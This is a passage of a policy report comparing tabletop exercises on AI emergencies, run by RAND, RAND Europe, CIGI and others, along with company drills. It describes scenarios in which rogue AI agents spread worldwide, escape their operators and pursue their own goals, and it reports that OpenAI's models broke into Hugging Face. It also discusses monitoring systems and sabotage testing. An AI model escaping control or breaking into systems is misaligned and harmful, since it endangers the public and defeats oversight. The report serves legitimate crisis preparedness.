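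Players in two runs discussed what to tell the public but disagreed about what they wanted the public to do. Some thought civilians might have to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others worried that vigilantes would wreck equipment that the country needed to recover. The players agreed that the government would need a clear message, whichever policy it chose.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. This is a reason to prepare early, but it is weak evidence of how likely such an event is or how hard a real one would be to contain. RAND deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI, and in the scenario the agents have spread around the world before the players know what they are. Players might have given more hopeful advice if they had learned about the agents while the agents were still confined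 to a few data centres. RAND has since written up 26 more games with other scenarios in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*.

#### What players asked of companies

Much of what the players wanted to do depended on private companies. They wanted the makers and operators of robots, vehicles and infrastructure to help shut down selected machines without causing further harm. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since the attacker might already control the software. Others worried about civil rights and about security, since anyone who hijacked a switch for a whole fleet could use it too. Many of the machines might be imported, so American officials would also need help from foreign manufacturers.

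The players wanted information from the owners of affected networks, because the government has limited means of monitoring what an AI does on private systems. They also wanted expertise from AI developers, since officials would have to examine the agents quickly, work out who had made them, judge whether the attack was deliberate, and find countermeasures. Players noted that most people with the necessary skills work in the private sector. They weren't sure whether the government should hire its own team or arrange in advance to borrow one from the developers.

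Some players in every run also wanted a plan to keep developing AI during the crisis, because they expected to need it for cyber defence. This could easily conflict with their wish to isolate data centres. A developer might get one request to disconnect its computers and another to use them to analyse the attack. The developer's own engineers would be best placed to say whether it could do both.

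### How far the results speak for officials

Most of the players were analysts, so the report doesn't necessarily show what American officials would do. The totals below come from Smith and colleagues' counts of each kind of player in each run.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
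| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** | **12** | **11** | **50** |

Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 seats. Current or former officials filled the other 17, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, and only one had government experience.

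The officials who took part were well qualified, and included former deputy secretaries and other senior appointees from several administrations, as well as people who currently make policy in their agencies. RAND invited participants from the departments of defence, state, treasury and commerce, and from the intelligence community. Its list doesn't include the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, or the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI. Both would be closely involved after a deadly cyberattack on American cities, and could have told the other players what the government can already do.

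The fourth run had no analysts, which makes the results more useful than the totals suggest. Any finding that appeared in every run also appeared among officials. These findings include the search for a culprit, doubts about a mass shutdown, the desire to counterattack the rogue AI and the belief that China's cooperation would be vital. Findings from only one or two runs, such as the argument over vigilantes, are harder to interpret because the report doesn't identify the runs. They may come entirely from groups made up mostly of analysts.

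Analysts can still be good players if the aim is to find gaps. A junior researcher may well notice that nobody has a list of vulnerable robots, but she is a poor guide to how a defence secretary would weigh the risk of war or whether he would trust the intelligence he was given. RAND could make better use of its repeated runs by reporting officials' and analysts' recommendations separately, so readers could see where experience in government changed the advice.

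### Two Moonshots: a company asks for help

The uncertainty in Two Moonshots is about what AI can do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

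The players had to decide whether to believe either claim and how much it would matter if China reached AGI first. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured faster and more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. As in Robot Insurgency, one uncertain judgement could shift American policy towards China from confrontation to cooperation.

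Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), question the idea of a decisive lead in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that expecting an overwhelming and enduring advantage drives countries into a dangerous race. They would have the United States concentrate on making its AI industry resilient and on countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. Offering players this strategy would be useful in future exercises, because they are otherwise strongly tempted to treat the race as one they must win.

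The company in Two Moonshots clearly stands to gain if the government believes its claim. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to help American developers, and discussed giving them access to sensitive or even classified government data. A government should want to test the company's claim itself before offering any of this. After 26 other games about the economic effects of AI, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommended that governments build the capacity to test developers' claims instead of relying on their reports.

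But even a government with excellent testers would need access to the model, and an exercise without the company is unrealistic on this point. The players could decide what to offer, but they had no one to negotiate with. A real chief executive might allow testing only under certain conditions or ask for the money first, and she might warn that her investors expect an announcement on Monday.

### Cyber Surprise: taking or sabotaging the rival's model

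In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, China gains an advantage that American officials can observe but don't fully understand. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article on RAND's findings in the newsletter Faster, Please!, RAND ran it six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior security officials.

In the scenario, China has built an AI system called LING MAO that can analyse, write and repair software. As it comes into use, American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks because someone is fixing the flaws they relied on at unprecedented speed. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China, but the attacker could also be an AI that has escaped its operators' control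 or a third party exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to escalate by sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting whatever access to Chinese networks the United States still had. Some suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". If China is closing one entry point after another, an agency that waits a month for better evidence may have no access left. This pressure makes the attribution problem worse, since the players' reason to act was strongest when they had the least information.

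Of the two main proposals, sabotage might slow the repairs and preserve some American access, but the United States would learn little about the system. By stealing a copy, it would learn what LING MAO can do and could perhaps repair American software too, but China would still have the original. If the AI had escaped China's control, the United States might do better to offer Beijing help than to attack its system.

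The suggestion to acquire LING MAO is especially relevant to the theft of model weights because the Americans would be the thieves. If people playing American officials think within two hours of taking a rival's model, American developers should assume that officials elsewhere have thought of taking theirs. The exercise isn't evidence of how often a government would approve such an operation, because players face no real retaliation and RAND's organisers supply the Chinese response to their advice.

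RAND has begun to study that interaction in a separate game, Breakwater. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the game as a way to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's AI progress, and what would make the rivalry more or less stable.

### Viral Uplift: when restricting the model may be too late

RAND ran Viral Uplift ten times with 119 participants, more than twice as many as in Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped create, and it causes a global pandemic. Meanwhile, several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar biological weapons. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found that the players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI had transformed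 the biological threat or only made existing dangers somewhat worse.

Participants also debated whether to restrict AI models or target the people and states that might misuse them. Restrictions don't reach copies the developer no longer controls. Intelligence agencies can look for people trying to make weapons, but they may miss a small group or an accident in a laboratory that nobody considered a threat.

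According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a summary of the RAND report, the exercises showed that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible. Players put more faith in vaccines and other medical countermeasures, threat detection and partnerships with companies, but they still saw a need to restrict access to AI and target malicious actors. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against a dangerous virus whether or not AI had helped create it.

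Surveillance therefore resembles the no-regret actions in Robot Insurgency. Officials can invest in it without first agreeing on how much AI has changed the threat or who is most likely to misuse it. This advice would also be sound after model weights are stolen, when the government has to prepare for what the thief might do.

### What officials see without companies in the room

In all four scenarios, the players act as government officials. A company makes a request in Two Moonshots, and officials will have to call companies in Robot Insurgency. The players learn about these companies from the briefing, and the organisers supply any facts that a company would know. Some players may know the industry well, though here they would have to argue on behalf of a government department. Girven mentions industry leaders among the participants in the series as a whole, and RAND has held other exercises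 with business leaders.

This arrangement lets officials admit that the government lacks a plan without embarrassing themselves in front of companies they may later have to regulate. They can also discuss sabotage, war and secret talks with China, which would be awkward with an AI executive listening. Because every player speaks for some part of the government, conflicts between its aims come out quickly, such as when one player is preparing for a fight over Taiwan and another is about to ask China for help.

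The resulting lists are also useful to companies. Robot Insurgency shows that officials may ask a frontier developer for network records, experts who can examine an unfamiliar model, and help isolating a data centre. The developer could find out in advance how quickly it can provide each of these and which staff would have to approve.

The players can't learn whether the companies would agree. A robot manufacturer may be unable to stop its machines remotely, or may fear being sued if it stops them. A developer's best engineers may be too busy protecting their own systems to help the government. Even a cooperative company may change the plan, for example by warning that shutting down a data centre would destroy the evidence officials need to identify the attacker. A facilitator can only guess at such responses if the company isn't taking part.

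RAND's exercises in 1995 suggest what industry representatives can add. The players broadly agreed that dramatic measures such as shutting down an infrastructure would be ineffective as a defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it during a crisis. The players in Robot Insurgency had similar doubts, but still asked for a shutdown capability in every run. The presence of telecommunications and information systems people in the earlier sessions may explain the difference, but the scenarios were also very different, and a rogue AI that has taken over factories is a much stronger reason for a shutdown. To separate the two explanations, RAND would have to run the same scenario with and without company representatives.

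Smith and colleagues already planned similar comparisons. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, start with better-protected infrastructure, or receive a finished playbook to criticise. These runs could show whether the capabilities players asked for would improve their decisions. For example, if players know that a rogue AI is responsible but still can't agree on what to ask of China, faster attribution will help less than the first four runs suggest.

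Including a company representative would also let the exercise start earlier in the story. The Principals Committee meets once a crisis is serious enough for the cabinet, and in Robot Insurgency 26 people have died by then. If weights were stolen, the developer may by then have spent hours or days deciding whether an alarm was genuine, whether to disconnect its servers and when to tell the government. An exercise that opens at the White House has to fix the outcomes of those decisions in advance.

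## Exercises for governments that do not control the developer: Germany, the Netherlands, France and Canada

The players in RAND's American exercises could assume that the leading AI developers were American companies, but most governments are in a weaker position. Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its models are 6 to 12 months behind the best ones, according to RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI*. In an AI emergency, a European or Canadian minister may depend on a developer under another government's authority, or on a domestic one that the state has funded to catch up.

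RAND Europe ran a tabletop exercise on a crisis of the latter kind with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and reported the results in July 2026. In spring 2025, a think tank and the Canadian government spent a day in Ottawa discussing a much wider range of possible futures.

### The FlowGPT exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe developed with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The organisers based the exercises on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, which reviews the evidence on AI's abilities and risks. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the cabinet in RAND's two-turn Day After format.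 The three sessions had at least 45 officials, compared with 17 current or former officials in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, so their findings are better evidence of how people in government think.

FlowGPT is a fictional frontier model whose developer the government has publicly backed and funded. In the first turn, criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. The turn tests whether ministers will act against a company they have supported. They have some influence over the company and could press it to block suspicious accounts, tighten its safeguards or restrict access to the model. But a restriction would also hurt honest customers and the company's business.

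In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is just as capable and has few safety constraints. Ministers can't have it withdrawn, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. They have to work out how the country can cope with a dangerous model that stays in circulation.

If the open-weight model came first, players would probably go straight to protecting hospitals and power grids, and nobody would have to decide what to do about the national champion. With FlowGPT first, they commit to a policy while they still have some control, then find out in the second turn how much of it still works. Repairing water utilities' software is as useful in the second turn as in the first, but suspending FlowGPT is much less useful by then, because the criminals can switch to the rival model while the state's own company loses its customers.

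This sequence also encourages players to be pessimistic about restrictions, since the rival is already as good as FlowGPT when it appears. If the rival were six months behind, a restriction would allow six months for repairing vulnerable software, which might well justify the cost to the developer. Organisers could vary the gap between the turns to see when players change their minds.

In a real attack, officials may not know which kind of model the attackers are using. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, couldn't tell whether its attackers had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, according to War on the Rocks. The company used a Chinese open-weight model to diagnose the attack, so a government that tried to suppress such models could also hamper defenders.

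The second turn is also useful practice for a theft of model weights, since in both cases nobody can recall the copies. But officials can download an open-weight model and examine it themselves, while a thief may keep a stolen model secret.

RAND's summary mentions six issues that dominated the sessions but lists seven. Players discussed when attacks amount to a national crisis, how to deal with a national champion, and how to manage a risk that they couldn't reliably measure. They also discussed the misuse of open-weight models, the protection of critical infrastructure, cooperation with allies, and ways to use the crisis to make lasting reforms.

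The summary combines the results from the three countries, so readers can't tell whether officials reacted differently in each, though they had reason to. French officials could easily picture the dilemma because France has a prominent AI developer, Mistral. Dutch officials would have found that harder, because the best-known Dutch company in the AI supply chain is ASML, which makes machines for printing advanced chips.

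### Deciding when an incident is a national crisis

The players had no agreed escalation threshold, meaning a condition that turns an incident into a national crisis with a different chain of command. As a result, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The delay could be worse in a real incident, because someone more junior would first have to decide whether the attacks were serious enough to call ministers. The exercise skipped this step by seating its players as cabinet members from the start.

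Players therefore named agreed thresholds among their priorities. A government could base these on harm. For example, it might decide that ministers will meet within four hours if AI-enabled attacks disrupt both hospitals and railways on the same day. Officials can check this without the developer's help, and it works equally well for FlowGPT and its open-weight rival. But a harm threshold is crossed late. If thieves copied a model's weights last night, they may not have disrupted anything yet, and the case would stay with the cyber agency until they did.

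A threshold based on what a model can do would give ministers more time, but it is harder to apply. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that developers have published substantially different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. If the threshold is vague, the cabinet could end up arguing about it too.

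A government could reduce this problem by using both kinds of threshold and attaching only modest first steps to them. If crossing a threshold only convenes ministers and triggers a request for the developer's records, the government can set it low and accept some false alarms. Ministers will want much stronger evidence before they shut down a product that thousands of businesses use, so that decision needs a separate, higher threshold.

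Thresholds are also of little use if nobody has prepared to act when they are crossed. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a state should know well in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. The FlowGPT players noticed that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players couldn't decide what to protect first. Some proposed simulating attacks on critical systems to measure that exposure.

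Such an assessment would also help with public warnings. Players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence. A hospital can act on an instruction to update a particular program tonight, but it can do little with the news that criminals have a powerful AI model. Officials need to know which hospitals run the program before they can send them that instruction.

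### Acting against a developer the state has paid for

A government that funds an AI developer has reasons to treat it leniently. In the exercise, acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting a governance failure and accepting the political and economic damage of turning against a strategic asset. An economy minister who had announced the funding would probably have more to lose from a suspension than an interior minister dealing with the attacks, and the two might interpret the same evidence differently.

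Players had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks independently, so they relied on the evidence the developer chose to share, which could easily be biased. They wanted governments to have their own technical experts and to receive information from developers regularly.

The fictional government had evidently provided public money without securing this information in return. RAND notes in its summary that funding and procurement would give governments leverage to get more of it. That leverage depends heavily on timing. Before it pays, a government can require the developer to report serious misuse within 24 hours, keep records that officials may inspect, and let government experts test each new model. During a crisis, its main threat is to stop paying, which may take months to hurt the company and could drive away the engineers needed to fix the model. An exercise could test this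 by giving players a realistic funding contract and asking them to find a clause they can use.

Independent testing is expensive, and European governments have only begun to build the capacity for it. RAND's study of Europe's readiness puts the EU AI Office's funding at €46 million and the UK AI Security Institute's at £100 million. Grimm reports in *Getting frontier access* that Germany's National Security Council has announced its own AI Security Institute. He argues that such institutes could also negotiate with American companies for access to their best models.

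The players' request for independent experts should be treated with some caution. The UK institute does this kind of work and helped develop the exercises, and players who can't check a developer's claims will naturally ask for somebody who can. But RAND's games on economic disruption led to the same recommendation, along with a call for playbooks on dealing with dominant AI companies, ranging from routine information-sharing to emergency intervention. This agreement supports the recommendation, but only to a limited extent, because RAND designed both series.

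Experts also need access to the model. To examine FlowGPT properly, they would need the developer's cooperation, especially for its records of who had used the model and for what. They could download the open-weight rival and test it themselves if they had enough computing power. So although ministers lose their leverage in the second turn, they no longer have to rely on a developer's claims about what the model can do.

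### Canada's day of scenarios

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on the exercise, describes breakout groups that each discussed a different scenario for the world in 2030. The exercise had no turns or injects, so it was closer to a planning workshop than to a strict tabletop exercise.

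The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. With five speeds, two levels of control and three numbers of developers, they had 30 possible combinations. They chose five scenarios, favouring those that raised neglected security problems over those that seemed most likely:

- **AI Stall.** AI barely improves, but businesses, armies and criminals everywhere adopt it.
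- **Precarious Precipice.** AI outperforms people at many tasks, and experts disagree about whether a sudden leap is coming.
- **Hypercompetition.** Two or more companies or states control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.
- **Hyperpower.** Only one company or state controls a superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI.** Nobody controls the superintelligence, which pursues goals of its own.

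In Hypercompetition, several developers reach superintelligence at about the same time, partly because competitors have stolen model weights and other design information. The groups discussed the resulting balance of power. They did not have to respond to the theft, which was part of the background.

The Hyperpower discussions show how a country without a leading developer thinks about its position. One group saw no benefits in a superintelligence under Chinese control, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They worried less about American control because they saw the United States as an ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping "to be on their good side".

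A turn-based exercise would have made the group go beyond hoping and form a plan. A facilitator could have told the players that the US government had just restricted Canada's access and that the prime minister wanted advice within the hour. They would then have had to decide what Canada could offer, whom to call and which services to protect first.

In the closing session, participants proposed several ideas that the FlowGPT players later reached too. They wanted objective measures of AI progress, with responses prepared for when a measure crosses a certain level. They also wanted an incident reporting system that would protect whistleblowers, and some proposed designating certain AI labs as critical infrastructure so that they could share information relevant to national security. The overlap is somewhat meaningful because the two exercises had different organisers, methods and players.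 The Canadian report describes wide support for incident reporting and calls from multiple participants to monitor AI's capabilities, but it gives no counts.

The mix of professions was itself valuable. Several participants said it was the first time people with such different perspectives had met to discuss these topics. One said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks".

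Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their policy options into two groups. "No regrets" actions, such as better incident monitoring and protocols for a coordinated emergency response, would help in most or all of the scenarios. "Necessary bets", such as off switches for a rogue superintelligence and an international agreement that could halt the development of superintelligence, matter mainly in one scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to pursue both kinds as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the worst outcomes are so severe.

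The report's proposals ask a lot of a government with limited staff. They range from retraining workers to forming citizen defence brigades, with no cost estimates or ranking. Canada also can't carry out the most important ones alone. According to the report, avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. If those governments are unwilling, the report recommends that others prepare agreements the leading powers could join later.

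The wide range of scenarios is still a strength. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. A government that had rehearsed only FlowGPT could make a similar mistake about AI. The Canadian method makes this less likely, but it is less detailed, since nobody in Ottawa had to decide whether to suspend a particular model on a particular day. A government could sensibly begin with a workshop like this and then turn two or three of its scenarios into tabletop exercises.

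### What each government can rehearse alone

A government that sponsors a developer can rehearse most of its response at home by inviting the minister who would sign an order, the officials who manage the funding and the company's engineers. The FlowGPT players were all officials, so the organisers had to supply the developer's perspective. With the company present, players could learn how quickly it can block an account and what it would refuse to do. They would still have to guess how foreign customers and their governments would react to a suspension.

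A government whose hospitals, banks and ministries only use a foreign model has much less influence. Most countries, including the three in RAND's exercises, are more likely to be in this position because European models are so far behind. Criminals can use the model against such a country, and the country can also lose access to it. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered the American developer Anthropic to block non-Americans from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot* calls this the first time that a government forced the withdrawal of a publicly released frontier model. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

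A government that uses a foreign company's model can rehearse the consequences of losing access to it by itself. It can find out which public services would stop, whether staff could do the work by hand, and who has a contact at the company. It can't realistically rehearse the decision to withdraw or restore the model, because the company or a foreign government would make that decision. If the control team plays the US government, ministers learn only what the organisers think the US government would do.

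Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a library of severe AI scenarios, which gives a rough idea of how much this lack of control matters. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But when they counted only actions that would decisively stop a crisis without serious side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%, more than any other action. These figures are very preliminary, since the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They are still consistent with the position of a customer government, which can mobilise its own institutions but needs the developer, or whoever runs the servers, to contain the model.

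Customer governments may have more leverage as a group. Dada notes that the Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes advanced memory chips, and Canada, France and Norway have abundant energy. She argues that each is a fragile source of leverage alone, but a coalition could use them to negotiate access to frontier models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises, that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Such leverage suits negotiations that last months or years, since withholding chip-making machines would not stop an attack this week.

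To respond quickly, allies need to agree on procedures beforehand. The FlowGPT players found international negotiations too slow, and they debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted countries or more broadly, even with potential adversaries. The EU's Cyber Europe exercise is already a suitable place to practise. More than 5,000 people took part in June 2026, when it tested an updated plan for cyber crises, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. The scenario involved attacks on rail and sea transport. In a future round, organisers could have the attackers use a model from a foreign company that isn't answering calls.

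Even the American government can't recall an open-weight model that people around the world have downloaded, so the difference between sponsors and customers largely disappears. Each country can rehearse a large part of its response alone, because there is no developer to persuade. Its experts can test the model, its agencies can warn the organisations most at risk, and its hospitals can practise working without their computers. It needs other countries to help slow the spread, for example by asking websites and cloud companies in their territory to stop offering the model. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 further games held in Europe or with European scenarios, so many groups already exist that could rehearse such a request. Stopping these services from offering the model would not remove the copies that criminals already have, so players would need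 to plan their defences for continued attacks.

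## What companies do in an exercise and what governments do

In the FlowGPT crisis exercise, officials could threaten the developer with suspension, but no one in the room could make a threat in return. In some other exercises, players run the companies, bargain with governments and keep research secret from them. Officials then face resistance to their plans that they wouldn't face when reading a briefing paper.

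### When players run the companies

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build very advanced AI. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge turned it into a structured tabletop exercise in 2019. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Tencent or Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. AI companies arranged four of the games for their own people. The other groups came mostly from universities, think tanks, training courses and conferences, so the players running a company usually didn't work for one.

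In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort between making AI more capable, making it safer and building products. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others are doing, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator works out the results, often by rolling dice. The limit of two actions is hard on governments, because an American team that uses one on an election and the other on Taiwan has neither left for a company's new model. Two turns represent four years, so the game covers a long rivalry, whereas the Day After exercises cover the days after an incident.

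The company teams spent a lot of time telling governments, including the rival country's, how important AI safety was, but put most of their research effort into capability. As they approached the most advanced AI in the game, they either hurriedly added the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the option to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, though many players knew the risks well and had argued for safety earlier in the same game.

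This may reflect the game format as much as how companies would really act. The teams had victory conditions, the session was about to end, and no one would face real consequences. Real developers have sometimes been more cautious. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had halted development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. But pausing development for a while is probably easier than holding back a finished system when a rival is about to release its own.

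The government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while the companies were automating jobs on a large scale. The designers had built part of this into the game, where companies race ahead and create problems for governments that don't act early. So the result isn't independent evidence that real governments are slow. A more informative result is that players struggled to think of effective rules even when they had actions available for them.

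Once companies were played by their own teams, the American company teams often wanted favourable regulation or resources before they would help, for instance with autonomous weapons. They also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese company teams did. When the US government and a company formed a partnership, the company often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the system.

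The teams playing Chinese companies and the Chinese government often sat at the same table and planned together without being told to. Most of the players were from Europe and the United States, so the games are better evidence of how Western players imagine Chinese companies than of how those companies behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these players were much more comfortable in Western roles, but doubted that confident players were accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one.

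Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. It usually happened in secret, and the victims were often surprised near the end to find that they had lost their lead. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their cyber defences, though an attack could still succeed on a roll of the dice. The games show how players who concentrate on research can neglect security until it is too late to fix. The rules made theft a good way to win, so its frequency in the games doesn't predict how often it would happen in reality.

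The evidence from these games is fairly weak. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the study, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also tried adding other teams in early versions, but players without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome, which fits the weak position of customer governments. Small start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that this missed the kind of company that came to lead the field.

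### Businesses and civil society in RAND's exercises

RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario included an even wider range of organisations. A company involved in an AI emergency may be a developer, a bank that uses the model, an insurer or a cloud provider. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five RAND exercises with interviews and earlier research to examine what such organisations could do under existing law.

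Most of the advice is about preparation inside companies. Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes could have a separate AI risk department, a formal route for reporting problems upwards, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use. Smaller companies could start by putting a named executive in charge, listing where they use AI, and making sure a person can override it in important decisions. Insurers and large customers could reward careful developers, while unions and community organisations could help people through job losses and give them reliable information.

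Most of these steps don't need a minister's decision, which is the main change from the cabinet exercises. A bank can list its AI systems this month. The steps focus more on private action partly because Cibralic and colleagues set out to look beyond government. Even so, a control team could use these steps to give business players real work. If a facilitator asks a bank's representative which services use the affected model, and she has no inventory, she is responsible for fixing that.

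Broader participation did not make players trust AI companies more. RAND's 26 games on economic disruption included a scenario called Business and Civil Society, and the players included business leaders as well as former officials. Players repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling the most powerful AI could resist oversight and capture the political process. RAND's 26 games on loss of control also used a scenario called Business and Civil Society. The two sets overlap in time and may share some games, so they may not amount to 52 separate tests.

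### A crisis at a lab with no seat for the lab

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. It began with ambiguous intelligence that a frontier lab might have lost control of an AI system. The scenario later added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) mentions roles for the CIA, the State Department and China, among others, but none for the lab.

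The players had to verify the intelligence, judge a proportionate response and choose a way to contain the danger. In a real case, somebody would call the lab within minutes. The call might settle the matter, or the lab's engineers might be as confused as the CIA. Nobody in the exercise could take that call, so the players practised coordinating agencies but not questioning the people closest to the event. One participant, Peter Huang, thought afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. He could judge that better for the government than for the lab, which may have had a manual the players hadn't seen.

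Including a company in an exercise helps only if its player has business interests to protect. In *No Man’s Land*, a game by the venture capital firm Lux Capital, eight players lead American AI companies, political offices and defence organisations. They have to weigh safety research against better technology, and long-term investment against short-term business goals. A player with no sales target or investors can agree to everything the government wants, and officials will then be too optimistic about how far companies would cooperate.

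### What AI companies rehearse on their own

Much less is public about the exercises companies hold internally. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. According to Ya Libnan's text of the story, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), the planning focused on educating members of Congress. The companies expected no regulation to pass before such an event but wanted to influence the laws that would follow it.

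Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI replied that its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and that it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. Its statement confirms that exercises take place, but not that they are about Congress. It also leaves out who takes part, whether anyone from government attends and what the company has changed afterwards. Tom's Hardware and NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* repeated the story, but both relied on Axios, so their coverage doesn't confirm it.

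Large companies normally plan for the political aftermath of a disaster, when lawmakers will need technical advice. But an exercise about Congress starts after the engineers have succeeded or failed, so a company can't use it to find out who would disconnect its servers at night. A developer that rehearsed only the aftermath might offer lawmakers well-prepared proposals but a poor account of how it had handled the incident.

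Some companies have set up procedures that an exercise could test. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes an OpenAI monitoring system that alerts staff when an AI agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its AI, but has concentrated on testing whether the monitors notice sabotage rather than on automatic shutdowns. A company could send an unannounced false alarm at 3 a.m. and check whether staff pause the activity within 30 minutes. This would be a drill rather than a tabletop exercise, and the company would not need a government's permission to run it.

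### Who can do what

The table below lists ten tasks that a frontier AI incident may require of an American developer and the US government. Other countries give their ministers different powers.

| Task | Who can do it | Who has the authority | What the company needs from government | What government needs from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The company on its own systems; intelligence agencies among foreign attackers | The company on its own systems; agencies within surveillance law | Warning that a foreign group is targeting it | Early reports of suspicious activity |
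| Contain | The company and its cloud provider, on servers they control | The company, unless the law allows an order | Intelligence on where stolen copies are running | A list of what it can switch off, how fast, and who depends on it |
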